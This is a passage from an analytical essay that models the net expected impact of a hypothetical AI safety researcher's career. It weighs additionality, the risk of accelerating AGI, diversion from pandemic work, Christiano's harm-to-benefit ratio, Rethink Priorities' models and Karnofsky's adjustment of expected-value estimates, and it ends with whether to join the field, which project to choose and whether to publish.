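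Dickens later reviewed part of the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and pointed to a different gap, in work to get safety ideas adopted, such as drafting laws and talking to policymakers. Quick estimates put funding for this work at less than 10% of the funding for research. Another estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, was that three times as many people research AI governance as campaign for it. Dickens argued that research suits a world in which AGI is more than 15 years away, whereas forecasts put the chance of transformative AI within five to ten years at 25 to 75%.

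These figures show an imbalance, but not that researchers caused it. Donors may prefer to fund research because it seems less political. If so, the money would not have gone to campaigners even with fewer researchers. Dickens also noted that many funders already look for neglected topics in technical research, which should limit crowding out there. The case for displacement is stronger when the same person could do either job. If the invented researcher is one of the few people who can explain technical risks clearly to legislators, her research displaces her own advocacy, and she can account for that without data on the rest of the field.

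A researcher could also add to other risk-reduction work instead of crowding it out. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, research done now attracts more researchers later. If ten people like her bring in one researcher of average ability who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, that adds 1.6 microdooms to the impact of each of the ten. For a newcomer, the direction of the effect may depend on whether she takes up a scarce supervisor's time for five years or becomes a supervisor herself after two.

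## What is the net effect, and how do the models differ?

All of the invented researcher's effects are now in microdooms, so we can put them into the accounting formula. Her direct effect is about 16. Her four minutes of acceleration cost 0.08 if each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, and other risk-reduction work loses 0.65. If nobody else would have done her safety work, her net effect is

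1 × (16 − 0.08) − 0.65 = 15.3 microdooms

Hazem guessed that only 30% of a newcomer's work is additional. With his figure, her net effect is

0.3 × (16 − 0.08) − 0.65 = 4.1 microdooms

The lower additionality reduces her benefit by 11 microdooms, about 15 times as much as timing and diversion together. Her net effect would be zero at an additionality of 4%, which might apply to someone whose employer had an almost equally good candidate waiting.

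The effect on AGI timing barely changes these totals, although some critics consider it a main objection to safety research. Christiano reached a similar result in 2023 by comparing whole fields instead of modeling one researcher.

### Christiano's ratio of harm to benefit

In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano told Conjecture that its argument needed numbers, and offered some of his own. He wanted to know how much harm safety researchers do by advancing capabilities, as a fraction of the good they do by advancing safety. His estimate multiplies three quantities:

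- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- B is the capabilities progress they make by accident, relative to what they would make if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is the harm from a month of capabilities progress, relative to the good from a month of safety progress. He guessed 10.

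To see why the three multiply, take a month in which the safety field makes its usual progress, and call the value of that progress 1. If all its members had worked on capabilities instead, they would have supplied a share A of that month's capabilities research. As safety researchers they supply only A × B. Each month of capabilities progress does C times as much harm as the safety progress does good, so

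**harm / benefit = A × B × C**

This comes to 1% at the low end (0.01 × 0.1 × 10) and 10% at the high end (0.1 × 0.1 × 10).

Christiano thought the true figure was nearer 1%. By setting C to 10, he had already assumed that safety research is only about a tenth of everything that makes AI safer. But he had treated capabilities research as the only thing that brings AGI closer, although he believed it was less than 30% of what does. Multiplying by 0.3 lowers the range to between 0.3% and 3%.

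With newer headcounts, A is still within his range. If the safety field has 1,100 people, A is 10% with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 2% with 50,000. Glass.ai's count of safety staff at four leading companies gives about 3.4%, which may be too low because the total includes salespeople and lawyers. With A at 3.4%, the ratio is also 3.4%, or 1% after the 30% correction.

Headcounts may mislead if AI agents speed up one kind of research more than the other. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI* pointed out that pretraining researchers already have a good, easy-to-compute measure of success in perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. The commenter expected such a measure to be harder to find for most other capabilities work. Suppose agents multiplied capabilities research by ten and did nothing for safety research. This would reduce A from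 10% to about 1%, and Christiano's ratio would fall with it. A low ratio is therefore no evidence that safety research is keeping up. In this case the world would be in more danger, because AGI would arrive sooner and the safety field would have done less by then.

For the hypothetical researcher, the harm from speeding up AGI is 0.5% of her direct effect at one percentage point of risk per year, or 1.6% if a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. These ratios are close to Christiano's, but both methods use several of his guesses, so the agreement is mostly a check on the arithmetic.

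The result changes a great deal with B, so the table includes the higher values that Christiano expected from others in the field.

| B | Ratio of harm to benefit | After the 30% correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% to 10% | 0.3% to 3% |
| 1 | 10% to 100% | 3% to 30% |
| 10 | 100% to 1,000% | 30% to 300% |

He wrote that the side effects would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and a major consideration in choosing a project if B were 10. With A at 10% and the correction included, harm equals benefit when B is about 3.3. For the harm to exceed the benefit, a safety project would have to advance capabilities more than three times as fast as the same people could if they were trying to.

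C is just as uncertain. Christiano asked whether two, ten or a hundred other kinds of activity reduce AI risk about as much as safety research does, and he thought C had been far below 10 in the past. Setting C to 100 would raise the ratio as much as setting B to 1.

Christiano still thought researchers should prefer topics that speed up AI less, other things being equal, but he warned against ruling out large areas. He guessed that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would lose the field at least two to four times as much as doing 30% less of everything, partly because more people would crowd into the remaining topics. If so, the loss would be much larger than the harm avoided, which is worth 1% of the benefit.

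He also suspected that many people who call safety research harmful really doubt that it makes AI safer. If a project contributes nothing to safety, its ratio of harm to benefit is infinite, however small the harm. The accounting formula avoids this problem because it subtracts the harm instead of dividing by the benefit. A useless project with the invented researcher's side effects would add 0.08 microdooms of risk through its effect on timing, and the larger loss would be the useful work she could have done instead.

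The ratio covers only accidental side effects. Christiano thought deliberately advancing AI for the sake of safety, for example to give cautious developers more influence, was a much bigger issue. In 2023 he judged that OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety overall. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, but had "significant unease" about its plan and would not have pursued it himself. Conjecture replied that deliberate acceleration was its main concern too, and asked why he would not take part in something he expected to be good. If the invented researcher later took a job building frontier models, the estimate of her effect would depend on who is right in this dispute, and a B of 0.1 would be far too low.

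### Allowing for research that backfires

The total of 15.3 microdooms uses a single positive number for the researcher's direct effect. Her work might achieve nothing or make AI more dangerous, even if it doesn't change the date of AGI. Rethink Priorities (2023) built a software tool that includes these possibilities when comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

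Users of the tool enter a range for each uncertain input instead of a single value. The program draws 150,000 sets of inputs from those ranges and calculates a result for each. For each set, it also selects at random whether the project has no effect, helps or backfires. Multiplying the benefit by its chance of success would give the same average, but Rethink Priorities wanted users to see how often a project with a high average does nothing.

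A companion report by Rethink Priorities (2023) applies the same idea to twelve hypothetical projects that each cost $100 million. It gives enough figures to work out the expected value by hand:

**expected risk reduction = p × b × [g − (1 − g) × h]**

- p is the chance that the project has any effect
- g is the chance that an effect, if there is one, is good
- b is the risk removed if the effect is good
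- h is the size of the harm if the effect is bad, relative to b

In one scenario p is 0.9, g is 0.9, h is between 0.1 and 0.6, and b is between 0.5 and 5 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms. The published averages fit lognormal distributions, in which low values are more common than high ones, with a mean of about 2.0 for b and 0.28 for h. The expected reduction is then

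0.9 × 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.28) = 1.6 basis points per billion dollars

If g falls to 0.55 and nothing else changes, the result is 0.8, so raising the chance of harm from 10% to 45% halves the project's value but leaves it positive.

The sign of a project's expected value depends only on g, the share of effects that are good, and h, the average size of harms relative to benefits. The expected value is positive if g is greater than h / (1 + h). If harms are as large as benefits, more than half of all effects must be good. If harms average 0.28 times the size of benefits, 22% is enough. The chance of having no effect moves the expected value closer to zero but can't change its sign.

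The table converts some of the twelve scenarios into microdooms for $750,000, the invented researcher's salary over five years.

| Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Microdooms for $750,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
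| 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 43 |

At 16 microdooms for $750,000, the invented researcher removes 213 basis points of risk per billion dollars, 30 times the best result the companion report describes as possible. The report classes the last two rows of the table as implausible and describes risk reductions of that size as larger than even most optimistic researchers project. The $750,000 covers her salary but not computing power, supervision or office space. If those tripled her cost, the gap would still be tenfold.

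So either the logarithmic model behind her 16 microdooms overestimates the effect or the scenarios are too pessimistic. Part of the difference may again be that good researchers are scarcer than money. Still, if the scenarios are reasonable, 16 is a very high estimate.

The lower estimates don't make her net effect negative by themselves. At 0.54 microdooms, her safety work would be worth less than the 0.65 she takes from other causes. But the 0.65 assumes that work on other risks averts between 1 and 6.7 microdooms per million dollars, and the report's best possible scenario averts only 0.72. Unless we have a reason to be more sceptical about safety work, we should divide the value of her pandemic work by 30 as well. The loss to other causes then falls to 0.02, and her net effect is positive again.

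Multiplying her 16 microdooms by these probabilities is right only if 16 is what she achieves when her work helps. In that case, the probabilities in the table's first three rows reduce her direct effect to 1.2, 6.1 and 12.6 microdooms. If the 5% risk reduction per doubling of the field is already an average over success, failure and harm, multiplying would count the failures twice.

The 2023 tool's default inputs are a poor guide to a typical safety project. Rethink Priorities intended to base them on the best evidence and expert opinion, but struggled to get agreement and advised users to put "very little trust" in them. By default, a small AI safety project removed between 1 and 55 microdooms if it succeeded. A project costing more than $8 billion had only a 2.7% chance of any effect and about a 1.9% chance of a good one. Some readers thought both settings were far too pessimistic. The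 team replied that alignment might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough not to need it, and that getting developers to adopt a solution would be difficult either way. It accepted that billions of dollars might well have a higher chance of changing something and a lower chance of changing it for the better.

Simulations are also unreliable for such rare events. If the tool counts a very long future, the average from 150,000 runs swings between positive and negative, and stabilizes only after billions of runs. If the invented researcher averts 16 microdooms, she prevents a catastrophe in one run out of 62,500, so she would make a difference in only two or three of 150,000 runs. For a single career, it is better to calculate the expected change in probability directly.

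In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. The model estimates each recipient fund's impact over six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm. It also estimates how quickly each fund's cost-effectiveness declines as the fund receives more money. The model compares funds, but someone choosing between careers in safety and pandemic work could use the same approach.

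### What would make the total negative

The next table shows the invented researcher's net effect under different inputs. When the total AI risk changes, her direct effect and the harm from her effect on AGI timing change in the same proportion, because both depend on how much risk there is to remove.

| Inputs | Net effect if all her work is additional | Net effect if 30% is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 15.3 | 4.1 |
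| Direct effect of 6, because the field does 15,000 researcher-years of work before AGI | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Pandemic work was certain to be her alternative | 13.3 | 2.1 |
| Highest diversion cost, 6 microdooms | 9.9 | −1.2 |
| B of 1 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| B of 10 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| B of 10, and each year of acceleration adds 3 points of risk | −7.2 | −2.6 |
| Total AI risk of 3% | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Total AI risk of 0.75% | −0.2 | −0.5 |

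If B is 10, the researcher brings AGI 6.6 hours closer. If each year of acceleration adds three percentage points of risk, this adds about 22 microdooms, more than her safety work removes. She does less harm at 30% additionality because others would have caused most of the acceleration without her.

With B at 10 and full additionality, her net effect stays positive unless each year of acceleration adds more than about two percentage points of risk. McAleese estimates one point. Christiano's guess implies 3.4, but he would reject a B of 10. So anyone who expects her career to do net harm through timing has to believe both that safety research advances capabilities much faster than Christiano thinks and that each lost year adds more risk than McAleese estimates.

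A low estimate of AI risk can make the net effect negative even without any effect on timing. The total turns negative when AI risk is below about 1% if all her work is additional, or below about 3.4% if only 30% of it is. Both the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament that Hazem cites gave estimates below 3.4%. For people who agree with them, the decision depends mainly on what else the researcher could do and who would replace her. Someone who also thinks pandemics are less dangerous than Ord does should lower their estimate of the harm from diversion.

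### The published models side by side

The published models estimate different parts of this total. Taylor's 2022 table of career values appears below under its title, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*.

| Model | Effects included | Unit | Returns | Can the work do harm? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project's calculator | Direct | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Logarithmic | No | AI risk and the share a doubling removes |
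| Logarithmic microdoom model | Direct | Microdooms | Logarithmic | No | Current size of the field |
| Linear microdoom model | Direct | Microdooms | Constant | No | Total risk that a larger field would remove |
| Skewed microdoom model | Direct | Microdooms | Share of past results | No | Whether the person is in the top tenth |
| Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* | Direct | Expected value of a career | Average, later diminishing | No | The field's size and chance of success |
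| Hazem's calculator | Direct, with additionality | Equivalent donation | Logarithmic | Only in a later suggestion | AI risk |
| *The impact you might have working on AI safety* | Direct, compared with a replacement | Chance of saving the world | Depends on when AGI and the solution arrive | No | How close those two dates are |
| Christiano's ratio | Timing relative to direct | Percentage of the safety benefit | Constant | Yes, by advancing capabilities | B and C |
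| McAleese's model of delay | Value of time | Probability of catastrophe | Constant | Yes, since delay prolongs other risks | Yearly fall in AI risk |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Direct, including accidental harm | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | Constant | Yes | How long humanity lasts and how fast it expands |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Benefits and harms of each fund | Score under several moral views | Diminishing | Yes | Weight given to the distant future |

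None of these models subtracts the existential-risk work a person gives up when she changes fields. The 2023 tool comes closest, since it requires research on global health or animal welfare to do more good than a charity would have done by spending the same money on existing programmes. Rethink Priorities did not extend this part of the tool to existential risk.

Most of the models also leave out timing, which doesn't imply a judgment that it is unimportant. Christiano and McAleese address narrower questions about acceleration and delay, while Hazem and Taylor ask whether a safety career is worth having at all. We can combine their answers only if they concern the same person and the same kind of catastrophe.

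### Comparing them fairly

A fair comparison starts with one person's career. Hazem estimates the effect of 1.7 productive years, while the logarithmic model estimates the effect of a full place in the field. Hazem's corrected estimate of 0.62 microdooms becomes slightly negative if we subtract the loss from the hypothetical researcher's five-year diversion, but only because he counts much less working time. His 1.7 years should be compared with 1.7 years of pandemic work.

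The models must also count the same outcomes. The 2023 tool covers human extinction and smaller disasters, but not outcomes as bad as extinction that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. It would therefore give too low a result for someone whose main fear is that a small group will use AI to seize power. In the same tool, a project on natural disasters did about as well as the AI projects. The developers explained that, with the default settings, much of that project's value came from preventing relatively small disasters, which a measure in microdooms would not count.

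The calculation has to use the same beliefs throughout. A person who puts total AI risk at 0.75% can't also accept that each year of delay removes one percentage point, because nine months of delay would then remove all the risk. For the invented researcher, entering 0.75% for the direct effect and leaving the timing effect unchanged would make timing look 33 times as important as it should.

A point estimate doesn't show how widely the plausible answers vary. Suppose, with invented ranges, that we could be wrong by a factor of three about AI risk, three about the reduction per doubling and two about the size of the field. If all three errors went the same way, her direct effect could be as low as 0.9 microdooms or as high as 288. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and treating each input's range as a 90% range gives a 90% range of about 3 to 88 for the result. With a median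 of 16 and a lognormal distribution, the mean is 27, because a few unusually favourable combinations pull it up. Rethink Priorities also found that rare combinations of extreme inputs supplied much of the expected value, even for fairly ordinary charities.

Errors do not cancel if they have a common cause. Work on the most capable models might contribute more to capabilities and also take place when lost time is most dangerous. Suppose B has a 10% chance of being 10 and a 90% chance of being 0.1, and a year of acceleration has a 10% chance of adding five percentage points of risk and a 90% chance of adding half a point. If the two are independent, the expected harm from timing is 0.8 microdooms. If the high values always occur together, it is 3.8. The 2023 tool draws every input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that missing correlations could reverse its results. For example, if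 projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread quickly through space, the average project might do enormous harm.

Correlations also matter when comparing two careers. A commenter on the 2023 tool noted that it draws inputs separately for each project, even inputs that the projects share. Suppose there is an even chance that later catastrophes will cancel 61% of the benefit of anything the invented researcher does now. Her safety work, at 30% additionality, is worth 4.8 microdooms without those catastrophes and 1.9 with them. The pandemic work she would give up, assuming she would certainly have done it otherwise, is worth 2.65 without them and 1.0 with them. If we draw the future separately for each career, pandemic work comes out ahead a quarter of the time. But she would face the same future in either career, and when we use the same draw for both, safety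 work always comes out ahead.

Several common omissions make a safety career look better than it is. Using the field's average effect instead of the marginal effect raises the estimate about sevenfold for a field of 1,100 people with logarithmic returns. Using today's headcount for a growing field raised the invented researcher's direct effect from 6 microdooms to 16. Leaving out additionality, instead of using Hazem's 30%, more than tripled her direct effect. Displacing better safety researchers could lower her total from 15.3 microdooms to 10.5, on the invented figures used earlier. If her work also attracted $10 million of investment to AI, the resulting acceleration could reduce the total by up to one more microdoom.

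Other omissions make the estimate too low. The total leaves out people she might draw into the field. Counting them would triple a direct effect of 6 microdooms in Cotton-Barratt's second model, and anyone who counts the colleagues she might displace should count these recruits too. The total also leaves out AI accidents that would kill people without threatening humanity's future.

The effect on deployment could go either way and could be larger than any of these. If her research reassures a company about a dangerous system, a change of one part in 16,000, the figure given earlier, could cancel her direct effect. If it instead exposes a danger the company had missed, and the company waits, a change of the same size would double her direct effect.

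## How far should such an estimate guide a choice?

The invented researcher's total of 15.3 microdooms comes from a chain of guesses, so she may wonder whether to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued against acting directly on numbers like this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected that people treat a rough calculation as if it were the expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. He did not object to maximising expected value itself.

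Very good opportunities are rare, so when a rough estimate makes an opportunity look very good, the estimate is probably too high. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, corrects for this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and a beer with a hundred scores 4.88.

For charities, Karnofsky uses the likely size of the error in place of the number of reviews. He starts from a prior, which is what someone would have expected before seeing the estimate, and combines the two:

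**adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)**

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted value is 8. If it has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1. When the error's standard deviation equals the claim X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), so a claim of 100 has a lower adjusted value than a claim of 10. This is Karnofsky's answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger makes a threat so enormous that even a tiny chance that it is true seems to justify paying him. It is also why he distrusts people who multiply a huge estimate by 10% to be safe. The right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it is from the prior, and it may be much larger.

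We can do the same for the invented researcher's direct effect, using logarithms because her estimate is more likely to be wrong by a factor than by a fixed amount. Suppose she guessed 0.5 microdooms before seeing any model, which is close to the best result that Rethink Priorities considered possible for her salary. The model's estimate of 16 microdooms is 32 times as large.

| Error in the estimate, relative to the spread of the prior | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean, narrow prior | Adjusted mean, wide prior |
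|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 8 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| Equal | 2.8 | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| Twice as large | 1 | 1.6 | 8.3 |

One standard deviation is a factor of three in the narrow prior and a factor of ten in the wide one. A noisy estimate shrinks by nine tenths under the narrow prior but only by about half under the wide one, because someone with the wide prior already thought that a few careers might do an enormous amount of good.

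The adjustment therefore depends on how common very effective work is, and critics think Karnofsky's normal distribution treats it as too rare. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity does, which a normal distribution would make practically impossible. Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, agreed that people should adjust their estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought a normal or lognormal prior was wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging, and noted that a lognormal prior also leaves out projects that do harm.

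Karnofsky later clarified that his argument defeats a case for work on existential risk only if that case rests on the size of the stakes, with no good evidence that the work would help. He also gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated analyses support it. If the researcher had four unrelated estimates of 16, each with an error twice as large as the spread of her prior, the adjusted median would rise from 1 to 2.8. But she doesn't have four unrelated estimates, because the two models that give about 16 rely on nearly the same guess about returns per doubling.

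In a later post, GiveWell (2014) describes a related habit of asking for more evidence the stranger a conclusion's practical implications are. This counts equally against leaving a good job because of a spreadsheet estimate and against concluding that everyone should stop doing safety research because it makes the world more dangerous.

### What survives in a comparison

GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness estimates for grants extremely rough and warns readers not to take them literally, but still finds them useful for comparing one grant with another. If the same mistake affects two estimates, the comparison between them can still be right.

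Christiano explains why in *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*. Alice and Bob each evaluate one way of cutting carbon emissions. Each estimates the tonnes saved and multiplies that by their own estimate of how much good a tonne does. A tonne is worth the same in both cases, so its value shouldn't affect the choice, but their separate errors in estimating it can change which option looks better. Suppose Alice's option really saves 20% more carbon, they both measure the tonnes perfectly, and each misjudges the value of a tonne with a standard deviation of a factor of three. They would then pick the worse option about 45% of the time. If they had compared only tonnes, they would have chosen correctly every time.

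The same trick works for the researcher's two careers. In the earlier formula, the value of one more person depends on the size of the risk, the size of the field and the share of the risk that a doubling removes. If that share is the same in both fields, it cancels:

**safety work / pandemic work = (0.25 / 0.033) × (480 / 1,100) ≈ 3.3**

The 5% per doubling has the least evidence behind it of any number in the estimate. If it is ten times too high for both fields, her safety work averts 1.6 microdooms and her pandemic work 0.5, so safety is still 3.3 times better. Changing only the AI risk, from 25% to 3%, lowers the ratio to 0.4 and puts pandemic work ahead. Returns per doubling may also differ between the two fields, since biologists know far more about viruses than anyone knows about superintelligence.

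### Useless work and harmful work

Everything so far assumes that her work does some good, and people in the field disagree about how safe that assumption is. Christiano thinks such work is more likely to fail by being useless than by doing harm. He wrote in 2021 that he would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full-time, whereas he was a much larger part of the effort on alignment. Any acceleration he caused by accident should therefore be small compared with the good he did, unless his alignment work hardly helped, in which case he would have better reasons to drop it than the acceleration.

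Someone replied that safety researchers who are right about AI where most of the field is wrong might advance it far out of proportion to their numbers. This objection is serious for the few people who saw early that larger models would work, but weaker for the hypothetical researcher, whose colleagues at AI companies now share her beliefs.

Christiano made exceptions for people who seek political power or set out to undermine someone else's plans, and he sympathised with extreme caution in biosecurity, where doing damage is easier than preventing it. He also listed ways his own research could do harm without making AI more capable. It might help irresponsible projects look as if they are contributing to alignment, or lead people to worry less about the problem and so invest less in it.

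Yudkowsky, by contrast, sees harm as the normal result. Dickens concludes that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and a plan for avoiding further harm. He considers this more important than adjusting the inputs to a model.

Whether he is right depends on how common harmful projects are. Suppose a project either averts 16 microdooms or adds 16, and a good theory of past harm lets the researcher recognise a third of the harmful projects in advance. If 45% of projects are harmful, she averts 1.6 microdooms on average by choosing without the theory and 4.7 by choosing with it, nearly three times as much. If only 10% are harmful, the theory raises the average from 12.8 to 13.8. Raising her additionality from 30% to 60% would double the average in either case. Dickens's advice is therefore very useful to a researcher who shares his view of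 the field's history, but of little use to one who shares Christiano's.

His condition also assumes that past safety work did harm, which is the point in dispute. A researcher who doubts this can still meet a weaker version of the condition by naming what would make her own project harmful, such as a company treating her deception detector as proof that a model is safe.

### A higher standard of proof for acceleration

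Conjecture applies a similar rule to a narrower case. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who wants to advance AI for the sake of alignment needs overwhelming evidence, just as someone who wants to justify a theft does. It argues this because money and prestige reward people for finding arguments for acceleration, and because a single group can act on such an argument without anyone else's agreement.

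The point about incentives is sound in principle. Suppose someone is 20% confident that a certain acceleration would help, then hears a persuasive argument for it. If persuasive arguments appear 90% of the time when acceleration helps and 10% of the time when it doesn't, their confidence should rise to 69%. If incentives are so strong that they appear 60% of the time even when acceleration doesn't help, it should rise only to 27%.

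Shah denied that safety researchers' incentives look like this. He had worked on alignment at a university centre and at DeepMind, where he mostly noticed pressures against capabilities work: discomfort at contributing to a possible catastrophe, the approval of colleagues who cared about safety, and a preference for mathematical puzzles over engineering. He could find only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post arguing that safety researchers should advance capabilities, and much more arguing for caution. He also wished people would defend their claims instead of asserting them and then discussing who has the burden of proof.

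Conjecture replied that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too. Many of them work at companies that build advanced AI, and they care about status like anyone else. Shah said he would have accepted a warning that such surroundings might bias people. By the end they disagreed mainly about how strong the bias is, which probably differs between a university group and a company about to sell shares.

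Conjecture's other reason is stronger because it applies even if everybody is unbiased. Suppose ten groups each consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each group would have to cut its own error rate to about 1%. This is a good reason for a group to ask for more evidence than it would if it were the only one deciding. The argument is weaker if all ten groups rely on the same reasoning, since they will then tend to be right or wrong together. It also applies to any other step that one group can take by itself, including steps meant to slow AI down.

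None of this requires the case to be overwhelming. The rule applies to deliberate acceleration, so it would cover the invented researcher if she took a job building frontier models to make them safer. For accidental side effects, Christiano's ratio of harm to benefit is a better guide.

### Adding up small harms

Conjecture also called it dangerous decision theory for each researcher to dismiss their own acceleration of AGI as too small to matter. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, the whole field's three days add 83 microdooms, which is too many to ignore.

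But the benefits add up too. Even if each of the field's 1,100 members averted only a newcomer's 16 microdooms, together they would avert 17,600. Summing multiplies harms and benefits by the same number, so it can't turn a net benefit into a net harm. In Christiano's ratio, which already compares the whole field's side effects with its benefits, the benefits are larger.

Reasoning at the margin fails when several people could each do the same thing. Suppose two teams find a training trick that would bring AGI a day closer and add about 27 microdooms. Each team expects the other to publish, concludes that its own paper makes no difference, and publishes. Each team's arithmetic is right, but together they have caused all 27 microdooms. If the teams can talk to each other, they should evaluate publication as a joint decision. If they can't, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other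 will stay silent, publishing adds about 14 microdooms in expectation.

Thresholds cause a similar mistake. A single paper is unlikely to persuade a company that its model is safe enough to release, but a thousand papers might. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field's combined work reassures a company into a release that adds one percentage point of risk, and that each of 1,100 researchers is equally likely to make the contribution that changes the company's mind. Each contribution then has a 1 in 1,100 chance of being decisive, and adds about 9 microdooms in expectation. That is more than half the size of the invented researcher's direct effect, and about 120 times the risk she adds through her effect on AGI timing. She would miss it if she asked only whether her own paper would change the company's mind.

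### Whether to join

Her safety work came out 3.3 times better than pandemic work before accounting for whether someone else would do the work in her place. If 30% of her safety work and half of her pandemic work would not get done without her, the advantage falls to about two times.

That difference is too small to settle the matter. GiveWell has historically doubted any difference of less than two to three times between charities, and its inputs are much better than hers. One of GiveWell's difficulties is that two respected counts of malaria deaths in Africa in 2015, 394,000 and about 630,000, differ by a factor of 1.6. Published estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than 60. Hazem, who is thinking of adapting his calculator to pandemics and nuclear war, would act on such a comparison only if one career looked about five times better.

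If the ratio is two, she should give more weight to what she knows about herself. In the skewed microdoom model, a researcher at the 90th percentile achieves almost nine times as much as the median researcher, so evidence that she is unusually good at one of the two jobs could easily outweigh everything the models contain about the fields.

She could also try safety research before committing to it. Some people argue that the field should continue even if its value is uncertain, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. Others reply that once people earn their living from a kind of work, it can be very hard to stop, especially if only they can judge it.

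A small calculation shows how much depends on being able to stop. Suppose five years of safety work has a 40% chance of averting 10 more microdooms than pandemic work would, and a 60% chance of averting 5 fewer. The researcher will find out which after a year, and the pandemic job will still be open to her.

| What she does if safety work turns out worse | Expected gain over pandemic work, in microdooms |
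|---|---|
| Always leaves after a year | 3.4 |
| Leaves half the time | 2.2 |
| Never leaves | 1.0 |

More than two thirds of the value of joining comes from her willingness to leave. She can protect that value by deciding beforehand what result would make her leave, and by asking someone outside the field to judge whether it has occurred.

Funders can stop supporting a whole field, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it ended its nuclear grants after an unfavourable evaluation. But Toma feared that the nuclear field would lose its experts for good, which suggests that restarting is harder than stopping. That supports keeping a small safety field alive through a period of doubt, but not expanding it, since every new post adds someone with a reason to defend the work.

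### Which project to choose

Once she has joined, her comparisons become more reliable. Two safety projects share the same AI risk, field size and returns per doubling, so these cancel. She only has to estimate how much each project would help and how much it would advance capabilities.

People often combine the two into a single test of whether a project advances alignment more than capabilities. *What just happened?* suggests that the test began as a background consideration and did little to guide the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2015, Nate Soares described the institute's research as a search for what people would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler.

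A safety researcher can use the models to estimate how much safety benefit to give up for a project with no side effects. If a year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk and she advances capabilities 10% as much as a capabilities researcher does, she should give up at most 0.5% of the benefit. The limit rises to 5% if she advances them as much as a capabilities researcher does, and to 47% if she advances them ten times as much. For most projects, then, side effects should only decide between options with about the same safety benefit. A project that might spread through the whole industry needs a separate estimate.

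Ruling out whole areas loses much more risk reduction. In the logarithmic model, shrinking the field by 30%, from 1,100 people to 770, loses about 6,200 microdooms. Christiano estimates that avoiding 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times worse, which puts the loss at 12,400 to 24,800 microdooms or more. Avoiding those topics would be justified only if work on them brought AGI more than a year closer, but the whole field's accidental acceleration is about three days. His multiple is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far too high.

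The project that looks best on a researcher's list will usually turn out worse than she estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upward. If ten projects are equally valuable and her estimate of each has a standard deviation of a factor of three, the one that looks best will typically look about five times better than it is. She may still be right to pick it, but she should lower her estimate of its value, and Karnofsky's adjustment gives a rough idea of how much.

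### Whether to publish

A researcher has the most control over her effect on timing when she decides whether to publish. Suppose a paper would avert 2 microdooms if other safety researchers could read it. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, the paper's harm would equal its benefit if it also brought AGI 1 hour and 45 minutes closer. On the starting assumptions, 13 capabilities researchers together have that effect in a year. Most safety papers speed up AGI far less than this, so she should normally publish. Her method for detecting deception might come close to that amount if developers could also use it to train more capable models.

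She can also send the result privately to a few safety teams. If that preserves half of the benefit and causes a tenth of the acceleration, private sharing is better than open publication when publishing would bring AGI closer by at least about an hour. Conjecture has rules for handling potentially harmful findings (an infohazard policy) because it worries about the side effects of safety research.

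A researcher who withholds an idea can't be sure how long it will stay secret, as the dispute over chain-of-thought prompting illustrates. If Christiano is right about that case, withholding a similar idea achieves little, because others will find it when it becomes useful. If several teams have the same result, the team most optimistic about the effects of publishing decides when everyone learns about it.

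The researcher can publish a withheld paper later but can't take back a published one, which favours waiting when the case is uncertain. A few months may be enough to ask a trusted colleague at an AI company how soon developers would have found the result without her. But safety researchers can't use the result in the meantime, and since AGI may be only a few years away, a long delay could lose most of the 2 microdooms.
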